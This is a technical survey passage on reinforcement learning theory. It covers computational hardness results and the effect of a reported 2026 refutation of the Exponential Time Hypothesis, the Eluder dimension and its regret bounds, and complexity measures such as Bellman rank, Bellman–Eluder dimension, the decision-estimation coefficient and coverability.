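The losses in a linear MDP may also change from episode to episode. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) studies the case where an adversary chooses the losses for all episodes in advance and the learner sees only the total loss of each episode. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy. Earlier algorithms with regret of order √K were intractable, and the efficient ones had regret of order K^(3/4).

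Their method represents each policy by its expected features at all H steps, a vector with dH entries. A policy's expected loss is linear in this vector, so the problem becomes a linear bandit whose options are the vectors that some policy can achieve. This set depends on the transitions, which are unknown. For each candidate vector, the algorithm finds either a mixture of policies that approximately produces it or a linear inequality that excludes it from the set, so it avoids listing exponentially many policies. For a finite action set and a fixed starting state, the regret is Õ(d⁵H^(9/2)√K) and the running time is polynomial in d, H, A and K. In the running example, this regret bound is below the trivial bound HK only after about 10²⁶ episodes, so for now the result mainly shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the √K rate.

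### Problems with enough data but no fast algorithm

Some problems can be solved with polynomially many samples but probably not in polynomial time. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) gave the first proof of such a gap for reinforcement learning with function approximation in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*. In their MDPs, transitions are deterministic, there are only two actions, and both Q⋆ and V⋆ are linear in known features, so polynomially many samples are enough. They proved that no randomized algorithm can find a policy within ¼ of optimal in time polynomial in the feature dimension d unless RP = NP. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems, such as 3-SAT, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. RP consists of those that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes answer no when the answer is yes.

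The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into an MDP in which each state is an assignment of values to the variables. The agent sees a clause that the assignment violates and chooses which of the clause's three variables to flip. The version with two actions splits this choice into two steps. At least one of the three variables differs from its value in the solution, so some choice always brings the assignment closer to the solution. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution, but only a tiny chance of a reward if time runs out first.

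A 3-SAT solver can simulate this MDP without knowing the solution, because the formula determines every transition. It can replace the rare rewards at the end of an episode with zeros, and a polynomial-time learner would almost never see the difference. Any good policy the learner finds then leads to the solution. The argument depends on the rewards being random. If they were deterministic, the learner would observe the small expected rewards exactly, and a known algorithm solves that problem in time proportional to dH.

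Other results rely on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with v variables in time 2^(cv). The randomized version extends this to algorithms that make random choices. Assuming the randomized version, Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) that the same kind of problem with three actions takes time exponential in the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/4), up to logarithms. Their proof redesigns the game so that rewards at the end of an unsuccessful episode are exponentially rare. If d can grow slightly faster than any polynomial in H, the bound rises to about exp(√H), close to the running time of the best algorithm they know of.

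Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, studied the case where Q-functions are linear for every policy in a given set, and the learner has to match only the best policy in that set. With a generative model, efficient algorithms exist when every policy has a linear Q-function, but Karimi and Tan showed that the problem can be much harder for a restricted set. If the set contains the policies that pick the action with the highest linear score, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. For softmax policies, which choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the score, they proved a lower bound on running time that is exponential in about d^(1/3) under the randomized ETH.

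### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

OpenAI announced a disproof of the ETH on 26 October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, including a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is also a randomized one that ignores its coin flips, so the randomized ETH is false as well.

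If a theorem's hypothesis is false, the theorem is still logically valid but no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. The table shows the consequences for reinforcement learning. Its last row comes from *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), which studies how to improve a base model using rewards.

| Result | What it rules out | Assumption | After the refutation |
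|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues (2022) | Polynomial time when Q⋆ and V⋆ are linear | RP ≠ NP | Survives |
| Kane and colleagues (2022) | Time d^O(log d / log log d) for the same problem | Randomized ETH | Loses its support |
| Kane and colleagues (2023) | Time below about exp(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4))), or exp(√H) for large d | Randomized ETH | Loses its support |
| Karimi and Tan, highest-score policies | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Survives |
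| Karimi and Tan, softmax policies | Time below about exp(d^(1/3)) | Randomized ETH | Loses its support |
| *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* | Polynomial data and time together, for linear softmax policies | Randomized ETH | Loses its support |

With linear Q⋆ and V⋆, there is therefore still no polynomial-time algorithm unless RP = NP. The refutation removes only the evidence that the time must be quasi-polynomial or exponential. It doesn't provide a faster learner, because the proofs convert 3-SAT into reinforcement learning, not the reverse. Even for 3-SAT, the new algorithms have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026)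 estimates that methods like Anthropic's gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

A weaker conjecture could restore most of the exponential bounds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(v^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms take time 2^O(v log log v / √log v), which is consistent with this claim. The paper also states a randomized version of the hypothesis.

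Their general theorem covers only ordinary reductions, but the same calculation should apply to reductions that simulate an MDP. The d^(1/4) in the 2023 bound means that a formula with v variables becomes an MDP with about v⁴ features. A learner that runs in time exp(d^(1/4−ε)) would then solve 3-SAT in time of about exp(v^(1−4ε)), which the randomized hypothesis rules out. The exponents in the lower bounds, 1/4 here and 1/3 for softmax policies, would therefore fall only by an arbitrarily small amount.

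A learner that beat the quasi-polynomial bound from 2022 would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in time 2^O(v/log v). This is faster than the 2026 algorithms, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule it out, so restoring the exact bound would require a separate conjecture about such formulas.

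## What is Eluder dimension, and how does it bound regret?

The bounds for finite and linear MDPs measure uncertainty with visit counts or with the matrix Λ. A learner that picks its estimate from a general function class, such as the neural networks of one architecture, has neither, so it needs another way to tell how much its past observations reveal about a new input. In *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) proposed a measure that depends only on the function class. They compare the learner to reporters questioning a politician who wants to hide her position but must tell them something new each time. The Eluder dimension is roughly the number of answers she can give before the reporters work out her position.

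### Definition and examples

Let F be a class of functions. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₘ if any two functions f and g in F that satisfy

√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. In other words, functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs must nearly agree on x as well. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them. The ε-Eluder dimension of F is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it. Allowing any ε′ ≥ ε ensures that the dimension never increases with ε, which the regret proof needs.

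Suppose F is the set of all tables with three entries, meaning every function from the inputs 1, 2 and 3 to the interval from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. Two functions can agree on input 1 and differ by 1 on input 2, so input 2 is independent of input 1. For the same reason, input 3 is independent of inputs 1 and 2. A fourth input would have to repeat one of these three, and any two functions that nearly agree on all three would nearly agree on the repeat, so it would not be independent. The dimension is therefore 3. By the same argument, a table with SA entries has dimension SA.

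**Threshold functions.** Let the inputs be 1, …, n, and let the class contain the zero function and, for each i, the function fᵢ that is 0 below i and 1 from i onwards. In the sequence 1, 2, …, n, each input i is independent of its predecessors, because fᵢ and the zero function agree on all of them and differ at i. The dimension is therefore n, but a learner that can choose the inputs can find the threshold among a thousand points with about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. If the values are rewards, input n is always a best choice, so a learner that plays it has no regret. An optimistic learner that breaks ties badly could still try 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Eluder dimension describes the worst order in which a learner might meet the inputs, and Foster and Rakhlin warn that it can be "overly pessimistic".

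*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compares the eluder dimension with the star number, which requires each input to be independent of all the others, not only those before it. The star number of the threshold functions is only 2.

**Indicator functions.** In other classes, a large dimension reflects real difficulty. Suppose each function is 1 at one of n inputs and 0 at the rest. The dimension is again of order n, and if the functions are rewards, every learner needs about n attempts to find the right action. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling*, point out that with a continuum of actions, every algorithm has regret K over K rounds. Yet the class is easy in supervised learning, where always predicting 0 is wrong on only one input in n. Its VC dimension, the standard measure of how much data a supervised learner needs,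 is 1.

For linear functions of d features, the Eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). The proof resembles that of the elliptical potential lemma, because each independent input multiplies the determinant of a matrix like Λ by at least 3/2. For d = 50, ε = 0.01, and features and weights of length at most 1, Russo and Van Roy's explicit bound on the dimension is about 2,800.

An example with a single feature shows where the logarithm comes from. Let f(x) = wx, with w and x between 0 and 1, and let ε be 0.001. One exact observation would determine w, but each of the ten inputs 1/512, 1/256, …, ½, 1 is still independent of its predecessors. Two weights that differ by 0.512 give values within ε of each other at 1/512, but their values at 1/256 differ by 0.002. In the same way, weights that nearly agree at all the earlier inputs can still differ by more than ε at the next, which is twice as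 large as the last.

The classic examples of function classes with low Eluder dimension are tables, linear functions and generalized linear functions, which apply a fixed increasing curve to a linear score. Li and colleagues found a class whose Eluder dimension is d, but representing it as a generalized linear model takes a number of features exponential in d. The theory therefore covers more than linear models, although natural examples beyond them are scarce.

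### The regret bound for bandits

Consider a bandit in which action x has mean reward f⋆(x), where f⋆ belongs to F and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof for K rounds has four steps.

Before each round, the learner finds the function f̂ in F with the smallest squared error on past rewards. It then forms a confidence set of every function f in F whose total squared difference from f̂ on the past actions, Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ))², is at most β.

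We can choose β by comparing a fixed function f with f⋆. Let q be their total squared difference on the past actions. On average, the squared error of f exceeds that of f⋆ by q, with random fluctuations of order only √q. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of f exceeds that of f⋆ by at least q/2 − log(1/δ) in every round. If F contains 𝒩 functions, this holds for all of them at once with log(𝒩/δ) replacing log(1/δ). Since f̂ fits the data at least as well as f⋆, its q is at most 2 log(𝒩/δ). Setting β to this bound ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains f⋆ in every round. For a million functions and δ = 0.01, β is about 37, however many rounds have passed. For an infinite class, 𝒩 is the covering number, and β includes a small extra term for the approximation.

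An optimistic learner plays the action with the highest value under any function in the set. As in the two-armed bandit, its loss in that round is at most the width of the set at the chosen action, which is the largest difference between any two functions' values for that action.

**Counting large widths.** Let D be the ε-Eluder dimension. The width can exceed ε in at most (4β/ε² + 1) × D rounds. To prove this, let G be 4β/ε² rounded up, and suppose we sort the actions played in those rounds into G groups. We go through the actions in order and place each in a group whose members it does not depend on. By the definition of D, each group can hold at most D actions, so if there are more than GD actions, one of them must depend on all G groups.

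Since the width at that action exceeds ε, two functions in the set differ by more than ε there. By the definition of dependence, their squared differences add up to more than ε² on each group, and so to more than Gε² ≥ 4β in total. But both functions are within √β of f̂, so their total squared difference is at most 4β, which is a contradiction.

**Adding up the widths.** Now sort the widths from largest to smallest. If the t-th largest is w, then at least t rounds have a width of w or more, so t is at most about (4β/w² + 1) × D. Solving for w gives w ≤ √(4βD/(t − D)). The first D widths are at most 1 each, and summing the rest as in the two-armed bandit gives

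regret ≤ D + 4√(DβK) + 1/K,

where D is now the dimension at scale 1/K² and the last term covers widths below that scale. Since β is of order log 𝒩, the regret is of order √(D × log 𝒩 × K). With D = 50, β = 37 and a million rounds, the bound is about 172,000, or 0.17 per round.

The covering number factor determines how much data the learner needs to avoid fitting noise, as in supervised learning, and the Eluder dimension determines how often a function that fits the past can still be wrong about the next action. For linear functions, both factors are of order d, up to logarithms, and the resulting regret of order d√K matches the lower bound. For n unrelated arms, both are of order n, which gives n√K instead of the optimal √(nK). The general proof loses a factor of √n because it controls the errors on all arms together, whereas a specialised proof gives each arm its own confidence interval.

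Finding the best action under any function in the set can be very hard. Posterior sampling avoids this search, and Russo and Van Roy prove a bound of the same order for its Bayesian regret.

### When the best cost is small

Suppose the learner must minimize costs between 0 and 1, such as the failure rates of different machine settings. If the best setting fails with probability η, the variance of its results is below η, so a small η should make learning easier. A small-cost bound, also called a first-order bound, replaces √K with √(ηK) and adds a term that grows at most logarithmically with K. For η = 0.0001, the leading term is a hundred times smaller.

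*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the standard dimension can eliminate this advantage. Its main example is a logistic model, in which the mean cost is 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and the score u is linear in d features. If the weight vector has length at most B, costs can be as low as about e^(−B). The curve is then so much flatter at low scores than in the middle that logistic functions can behave like indicator functions.

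The nearly orthogonal vectors from the hidden-action MDP give an example. For d = 8,000 there are 1.2 trillion unit vectors vᵢ whose pairwise inner products lie between −1/6 and 1/6. Let action i have the features (1, vᵢ)/√2, and let B be 40. The weights 40 × (−1, vᵢ)/√2 produce a score of 0 at action i and at most −16.6 at every other action. The resulting function is ½ at action i and below 0.0000001 elsewhere. If the true cost is about e^(−20) for every action, each such function is almost indistinguishable from the truth until the learner tries the action where that function is ½. At ε = 0.1, all 1.2 trillion actions therefore form a sequence in which each is independent of its predecessors. For linear functions with the same features and weights, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension is about 550,000.

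Bakhtiari and colleagues use the logarithmic loss because squared loss cannot give small-cost bounds. They prove a general lower bound showing that the eluder dimension for this loss can grow exponentially with the smaller of B and d − 1, and conclude that this growth can completely cancel the benefit of a small η. The growth they prove is much slower than this would require, since the exponent in their logistic bound is only min(B, d − 1)/4,300. But existing regret bounds based on the standard dimension contain the factor κ, the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. In this model κ is about 3e^B, which does cancel an η of e^(−B).

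They fix this by localizing the dimension, which means considering only scales between ε and some small σ instead of every ε′ ≥ ε. A function can count as a surprise only if its total disagreement with the truth on earlier actions is at most σ. At such a small scale, trying one action is usually enough to rule out the functions that imitate indicators. For σ up to 1/(4κ), the localized dimension is again of order d log(1/ε), without κ. Rounds with errors above σ still need a bound, and the counting argument limits their number to about 4β/σ times the dimension at scale σ, which does not grow like √K.

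Ignoring logarithms and powers of B, the regret is d√(ηK) + d²e^B. Small costs now improve the bound over d√K, but only once K exceeds about d²e^(2B). For d = 10, that is 2.2 million rounds at B = 5 and 49 billion at B = 10. The method also extends to episodic MDPs whose total cost is at most 1, through a version of GOLF that uses the logarithmic loss. Bakhtiari and colleagues describe the result as the first genuine small-cost bound for this setting with general functions. The result assumes realizability and a form of Bellman completeness.

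This is a corrected version of the paper. The original restricted the function class to a neighbourhood of the truth and added the number of rounds in which the learner's chosen function lay outside it. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) explain why that argument failed. A function had to be accurate at every action to belong to the neighbourhood, but the proof counted only errors at the actions played, and the true number of rounds outside the neighbourhood can grow in proportion to K. The corrected version, which credits Marc Abeille with finding a serious error, limits the scale instead of the function class, so it only has to count errors at the played actions.

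Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose a different fix for learners that see only which of two options a person prefers. They multiply the squared error at the new input by the slope of the logistic curve at the true value, so errors on flat parts of the curve count for less. For linear rewards, their algorithm has regret of order d√K + κd³. The leading term does not contain κ because the learner eventually compares near-optimal options with each other, and the curve is steepest when two options are nearly equal in value.

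### From bandits to MDPs

In an MDP, the learner can apply the same argument either to a model of the environment or directly to Q-functions.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, take the first approach. They assume that the reward function and the function that gives the average next state belong to known classes. States are vectors, so the definition of dependence uses the length of the difference between two predictions. The algorithm is posterior sampling, and its Bayesian regret is of order

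√(D_R × log 𝒩_R × KH) + λ√(D_P × log 𝒩_P × KH),

apart from logarithms and the size of the noise. The subscripts R and P stand for rewards and transitions. The factor λ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the optimal future value can change as the average next state changes. It is necessary in this proof because an accurate prediction of the next state does not guarantee an accurate value. For a robot near the edge of a cliff, an error of one centimetre can change the future reward from H to 0.

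The bound works well for smooth problems. In linear-quadratic control, where the next state is linear in the current state and action and costs are quadratic, the bound grows with the square of the number of state variables, while earlier general bounds grew exponentially. Osband and Van Roy also describe an optimistic version, but it is intractable even with a subroutine that can plan in any given MDP.

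*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) works with Q-functions instead. Its algorithm, F-LSVI, follows LSVI-UCB, except that the regression picks a function from F and the bonus is the width of a confidence set. Transitions are the same at every step, so the algorithm pools the data from all steps.

Their assumption is that for every function V from states to the interval from 0 to H, the class F contains a function f with

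f(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for all s and a,

where the sum runs over next states s′. Bellman completeness requires this only when V comes from a function in F. Wang and colleagues need more because the bonus can take the learner's estimate V̂ outside the class.

**The bonus needs subsampling.** As with LSVI-UCB, the proof has to cover every function that V̂ could be. In LSVI-UCB, a d × d matrix determines the bonus, but for a general class the bonus depends on the whole dataset of up to KH state–action pairs. Without subsampling, the logarithm of the covering number could therefore grow in proportion to KH, and so could β, which would make the regret bound useless.

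F-LSVI avoids this by computing the bonus from a small sample of the data. It keeps each data point with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, the largest share that the point can contribute to the total squared difference between two functions in F. In a table, each of N visits to the same entry has sensitivity 1/N. F-LSVI can therefore drop most visits to an entry visited a million times, but it must keep the only visit to a rare entry, which has sensitivity 1. Uniform sampling would probably discard that visit. F-LSVI gives the remaining points larger weights to make up for those it removed, so the total squared differences remain approximately correct.

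The sensitivities in a table add up to the number of entries visited. Wang and colleagues prove that in general their sum is at most of order D, up to logarithms. The sample then needs only about D × log 𝒩 distinct points, and specifying each one takes the logarithm of another covering number, 𝒩_SA, for the state–action pairs. This makes β of order H² × D × log 𝒩 × log 𝒩_SA, and summing the widths contributes another factor of D. The regret is therefore

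Õ(√(D² × log 𝒩 × log 𝒩_SA × H³K)).

The table compares this with specialised results when transitions are the same at every step. The episode counts are for the running examples, with H = 20 and ε = 1.

| Class | F-LSVI | Episodes | Specialised analysis | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, S = 100 and A = 4 | √(S³A³H³K) | 5 × 10¹¹ | √(SAH²K) | 160,000 |
| Linear, d = 50 | √(d⁴H³K) | 5 × 10¹⁰ | √(d³H³K) | 10⁹ |

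In the linear case, all three complexity measures are of order d, and the general bound is larger by only a factor of √d. Wang and colleagues can remove this factor with a sharper bound on the size of the sample, but that bound relies on a property of matrices with no known equivalent for general functions. The gap is much larger in the tabular case.

### Does this explain why practical algorithms work?

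Wang and colleagues point out that their algorithm needs only a function class F as input, like deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict Q-values. They conclude that their guarantees "provide a justification of why practical algorithms work so well". They say the assumption on F approximately holds for sufficiently expressive classes, such as deep networks.

However, a class expressive enough to satisfy the assumption may have a very large Eluder dimension. Suppose the MDP's transitions are deterministic, and let V be H in one state s₀ and 0 everywhere else. The class must contain the function that equals the reward plus H for every state–action pair leading to s₀ and the reward alone for all other pairs. With V = 0, it must also contain the reward function itself. Choose one pair leading to each state that some action can reach. The two functions agree on all the chosen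 pairs except the one leading to s₀, where they differ by H. Since s₀ can be any of these states, each chosen pair is independent of the others, and the Eluder dimension is at least the number of these states.

For a deterministic game in which every position can be reached, D is then at least S. The class must also contain at least 2^S different functions, so log 𝒩 is at least of order S, and the regret bound is at least of order √(S³H³K). A tabular method does better unless the number of actions exceeds about S².

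Random transitions allow a lower dimension, but only in MDPs that are close to linear. By a similar argument, the dimension at small enough ε is at least the rank of the transition probability matrix. If that rank is d, the transitions are linear in some set of d features. F-LSVI's main addition to the theory of linear MDPs is that the learner does not have to know these features in advance.

Wang and colleagues also prove bounds for a class that satisfies the assumption only approximately. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. Even if each required function may be wrong by up to 1% of H, the argument for deterministic MDPs still gives a dimension of at least 2,400, provided there are at least that many states.

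F-LSVI also differs from deep Q-learning in how it explores. Deep Q-learning usually explores by taking occasional random actions, which can need exponentially many episodes. F-LSVI relies on a bonus, which it computes by finding the two functions that differ most at a given input while still fitting the data. This problem has an explicit solution for linear functions but is a hard optimization problem for neural networks. Wang and colleagues compare their subsampling with prioritized experience replay, a practical method that reuses some past transitions more often than others. But that method ranks transitions by the error of the current prediction, not by how much they constrain the functions in the class. Their theorem shows that an optimistic algorithm can learn with general functions under strong conditions, but it does not explain why deep Q-learning succeeds without the bonus.

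## Which other conditions make learning with general functions possible?

The Eluder dimension depends only on the function class, so it counts every input at which a function can still be wrong, even inputs that no policy can steer the agent to. Suppose the agent in the example with *low* and *high* sees a different camera image of its state each time. A network that fits all past images could still be wrong about any new one, so the dimension can be as large as the number of possible images. But the agent can only change its chance of being in *low* or *high*, not choose which image it sees, so an error on a single image hardly affects the average error.

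The size of the function class alone can underestimate how much data reinforcement learning needs. Foster and Rakhlin describe a result in which the learner knows that the true MDP is one of S candidates, each with S states and two actions. In supervised learning, the amount of data needed to pick one of S candidates grows only with log S. In this reinforcement learning problem, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order √(min{S, 2^H} × K) once K is large enough. More recent conditions therefore measure how the function class interacts with the MDP. Their bounds assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so the earlier target of ε = 1 with H = 20 becomes ε = 0.05.

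### Bellman rank

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, start from the average Bellman error of a function f under a policy π. The agent follows π until it reaches step h and then takes the action that f rates highest. The error is the average of

fₕ(s, a) − r − max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′).

The average Bellman error of Q⋆ is zero under every policy. At each step, these errors form a matrix with one row per policy and one column per function. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these matrices.

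The table shows part of the matrix for step 2 of the two-state example. All three functions are correct at step 3. At step 2, f undervalues *high* by 0.5, g overvalues *try* in *low* by 0.2, and k has both errors.

| Action at step 1 | f | g | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wait* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *try* | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| either, by a coin toss | −0.125 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Each entry is the inner product of two vectors of length 2. For *try* and k, the vectors are the probabilities of the two states, (½, ½), and k's errors in those states, (0.2, −0.5), so the entry is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. The matrix therefore has rank 2, however many policies and functions we add. The rank stays 2 if the agent sees images, because we can average each function's error over the images that a state produces. In the binary tree with one rewarding leaf, by contrast, reaching each leaf requires a different policy.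 With one candidate function per leaf, the rank is at least 2^(H−1) − 1.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, OLIVE, eliminates functions in rounds. In each round, it picks the remaining function with the highest predicted starting value and follows that function's policy for a number of episodes. If the policy earns what the function predicted, OLIVE stops. The policy is then nearly optimal, because Q⋆ is never eliminated, so the prediction was at least the optimal value. Otherwise, the function has a large average Bellman error at some step under its own policy, and OLIVE removes every function with a large average error at that step under the same policy.

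Without sampling noise, each elimination at a step adds a row vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. This is because the chosen function had zero error under all the earlier policies but not under its own policy. If the Bellman rank is M, there can be at most M eliminations per step. In the two-state example, two eliminations at step 2 leave only functions whose average error is zero in both states.

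With noise, Jiang and colleagues prove that about M²H³A log(N)/ε² episodes are enough for a class of N functions. The factor A arises because OLIVE tests all functions on the same data. It takes a random action at the chosen step, which matches a given function's choice only once in A attempts on average. The bound requires realizability but not completeness. It also covers MDPs whose transition matrix has rank M, even if the learner does not know the features. No earlier algorithm was sample-efficient in that case.

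### Bellman–Eluder dimension and GOLF

Some problems have a low Eluder dimension but a high Bellman rank, and others the reverse. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, combine the two measures by applying the Eluder definition to Bellman errors and distributions over states and actions. A distribution ν is ε-independent of earlier distributions μ₁, …, μₘ if some function in the class has a Bellman error g with

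√( Σ (average of g under μᵢ)² ) ≤ ε, but |average of g under ν| > ε.

Like the Eluder dimension, the Bellman–Eluder dimension D is the length of the longest independent sequence. If the Bellman rank is M, D is at most of order M log(1/ε). If the class is complete, D is also at most the Eluder dimension.

Their algorithm, GOLF (global optimism based on local fitting), repeats three steps in each episode:

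1. Among the remaining functions, find the one with the highest predicted starting value.
2. Play its policy for one episode and store the transitions.
3. Keep a function f only if, at every step h, its squared error in predicting r + max fₕ₊₁(s′, a′) exceeds that of the best-fitting function in the class by at most β.

The comparison in the third step removes the effect of noise in the targets. At step 2 of the two-state example, *try* leads to a value of 1 or 0.3 with equal probability, so even the correct prediction of 0.65 has a mean squared error of 0.1225. Under Bellman completeness, the class contains the correct update of fₕ₊₁, so the best fit's error is about equal to the error from noise, and the amount by which f's error exceeds it measures the Bellman error of f. Without completeness, a function with large Bellman errors could be kept because no function in the class fits its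 targets better.

The regret proof follows the one for bandits. By optimism, the loss in an episode is at most the chosen function's prediction minus the policy's true value, which equals the sum over steps of the function's average Bellman errors under its own policy. Since the function passed the test, its squared errors under all earlier policies add up to at most about β, which is of order log 𝒩 up to smaller logarithms. The dimension limits how often such a function can still have a large error under a new policy. The regret is therefore of order

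H√(D × log 𝒩 × K),

and H²D log(𝒩)/ε² episodes are enough to find a good policy. For linear functions with d = 50, this is 4 × 10⁸ episodes, compared with 5 × 10¹⁰ for F-LSVI, even though F-LSVI pools its data across steps. GOLF also needs completeness only for functions in the class.

In this version of the dimension, the policy rather than the function chooses the action at step h. For problems with images, Jin and colleagues use a version closer to the original Bellman rank. The algorithm then takes random actions, which multiplies the number of episodes by A. Jin and colleagues give no regret bound for this version. In both versions, finding the most optimistic remaining function is intractable in general.

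**Bilinear classes.** *Bilinear Classes* (2021) generalizes Bellman rank in another direction by allowing other losses in place of the Bellman error. The result on linear Q⋆ and V⋆ comes from this paper. If a candidate has weights θ and w, and the true weights are θ⋆ and w⋆, its average error under a policy is

⟨average of φ(s, a), θ − θ⋆⟩ − ⟨average of ψ(s′), w − w⋆⟩.

This is again an inner product of a vector for the policy and a vector for the candidate. Other losses can measure how well a candidate model predicts the next state, so the framework also covers model-based problems that the Bellman–Eluder dimension does not. But it excludes some problems with low Eluder dimension, so neither condition contains the other.

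### The decision-estimation coefficient

A low value of any of these measures is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced a measure that also gives a lower bound for every algorithm. The learner has a class ℳ of models, each of which specifies the distribution of rewards and observations after every decision. In reinforcement learning, a decision is a whole policy and the observation is the resulting episode. For a reference model M̄, such as the learner's current estimate, the decision-estimation coefficient is

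dec(γ) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of E[ loss of π in M − γ × D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

Here the learner draws its decision π from the distribution p, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how easily data can distinguish two models. If the coefficient is small, whenever decisions drawn from p have high regret on average in the true model, they also produce data that show the estimate is wrong. The parameter γ sets how much regret the learner will accept in exchange for information.

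In a bandit with A arms, suppose that every arm gives a reward with probability ½ in the reference model, and that each alternative model raises this probability to ½ + Δ for one arm. Any distribution p over the arms gives some arm probability at most 1/A. If that arm is the better one, the learner loses about Δ per round and gains only about Δ²/A in information. The difference Δ − γΔ²/A is largest at Δ = A/(2γ), so the coefficient is at least about A/(4γ). If the learner sees the rewards of all arms after every round, the information is Δ² and the coefficient falls to order 1/γ.

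Ignoring constants and logarithms, Foster and colleagues prove that the best possible worst-case regret lies between

max over γ of min{ dec(γ) × K, γ }  and  min over γ of max{ dec(γ) × K, γ × log|ℳ| }.

The lower bound uses a version of the coefficient restricted to models close to the reference. The upper bound comes from the Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm, which re-estimates the model in each round and draws its decision from the minimizing p. If dec(γ) = A/γ, the lower bound is √(AK) and the upper bound is √(AK × log|ℳ|).

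The factor log|ℳ| comes from estimating the model. For unrelated arms it is about A, so the lower bound is correct. For linear bandits the upper bound matches the true rate, d√K, while the lower bound is only √(dK). *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the bounds but leaves this factor. According to Foster and Rakhlin, no general theorem can remove it.

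The lower bound reproduces the exponential hardness of problems where only Q⋆ is linear. It is also exponential in the input dimension n for a bandit whose mean reward is a single ReLU unit, the basic component of many neural networks. The upper bounds are mainly useful when the learner models the transitions. A learner that has only a class of Q-functions must include in ℳ every MDP consistent with them, which can make estimation extremely hard.

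### Coverability

Coverage usually describes a fixed dataset. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether a dataset with good coverage could exist. For a distribution μ over states and actions, consider the largest ratio between how often any policy visits a pair and how often μ contains it. The coverability coefficient C is the smallest value of this ratio that any μ can achieve, for whichever step is worst. Xie and colleagues prove that it also equals

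C = max over h of Σ (highest probability with which any policy visits (s, a) at step h),

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

In the two-state example, one policy has probability 1 of being in *low* and waiting at step 3, and another has probability 1 of being in *low* and trying. The highest probability of reaching *high* by step 3 is ¾, and it counts once for each of the two actions. The sum at step 3 is 1 + 1 + ¾ + ¾ = 3.5, slightly less than SA = 4. The sums at the two earlier steps are smaller (2 and 3), so C is 3.5.

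Under Bellman completeness, GOLF has regret of order H√(C × log 𝒩 × K) without using or estimating μ. The proof divides the visits to each state–action pair into two phases. The first lasts until the sum of the probabilities with which past policies visited the pair reaches Cμ(s, a). This sum is at most 2Cμ(s, a) when the phase ends, and μ sums to 1, so the phase contributes at most 2C to the regret at each step, regardless of the number of states. In the second phase, past data cover the pair well enough to relate its error under the new policy to the squared errors that GOLF has already bounded.

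It is essential that squared errors are never negative. OLIVE and the Bellman–Eluder dimension use average errors, whose positive and negative values can cancel. Xie and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which C is constant but OLIVE needs a number of episodes proportional to m, the number of irrelevant background states, while GOLF's regret grows only like √(K log m).

They leave open whether coverability is enough with realizability alone. Weaker forms of coverage are not enough. Every MDP has a distribution that covers only the optimal policy, since that policy's own data provide one, so assuming that such a distribution exists cannot make learning easier. They also prove an exponential lower bound for a condition that requires coverage only of the Bellman errors of functions in the class, averaged over steps.

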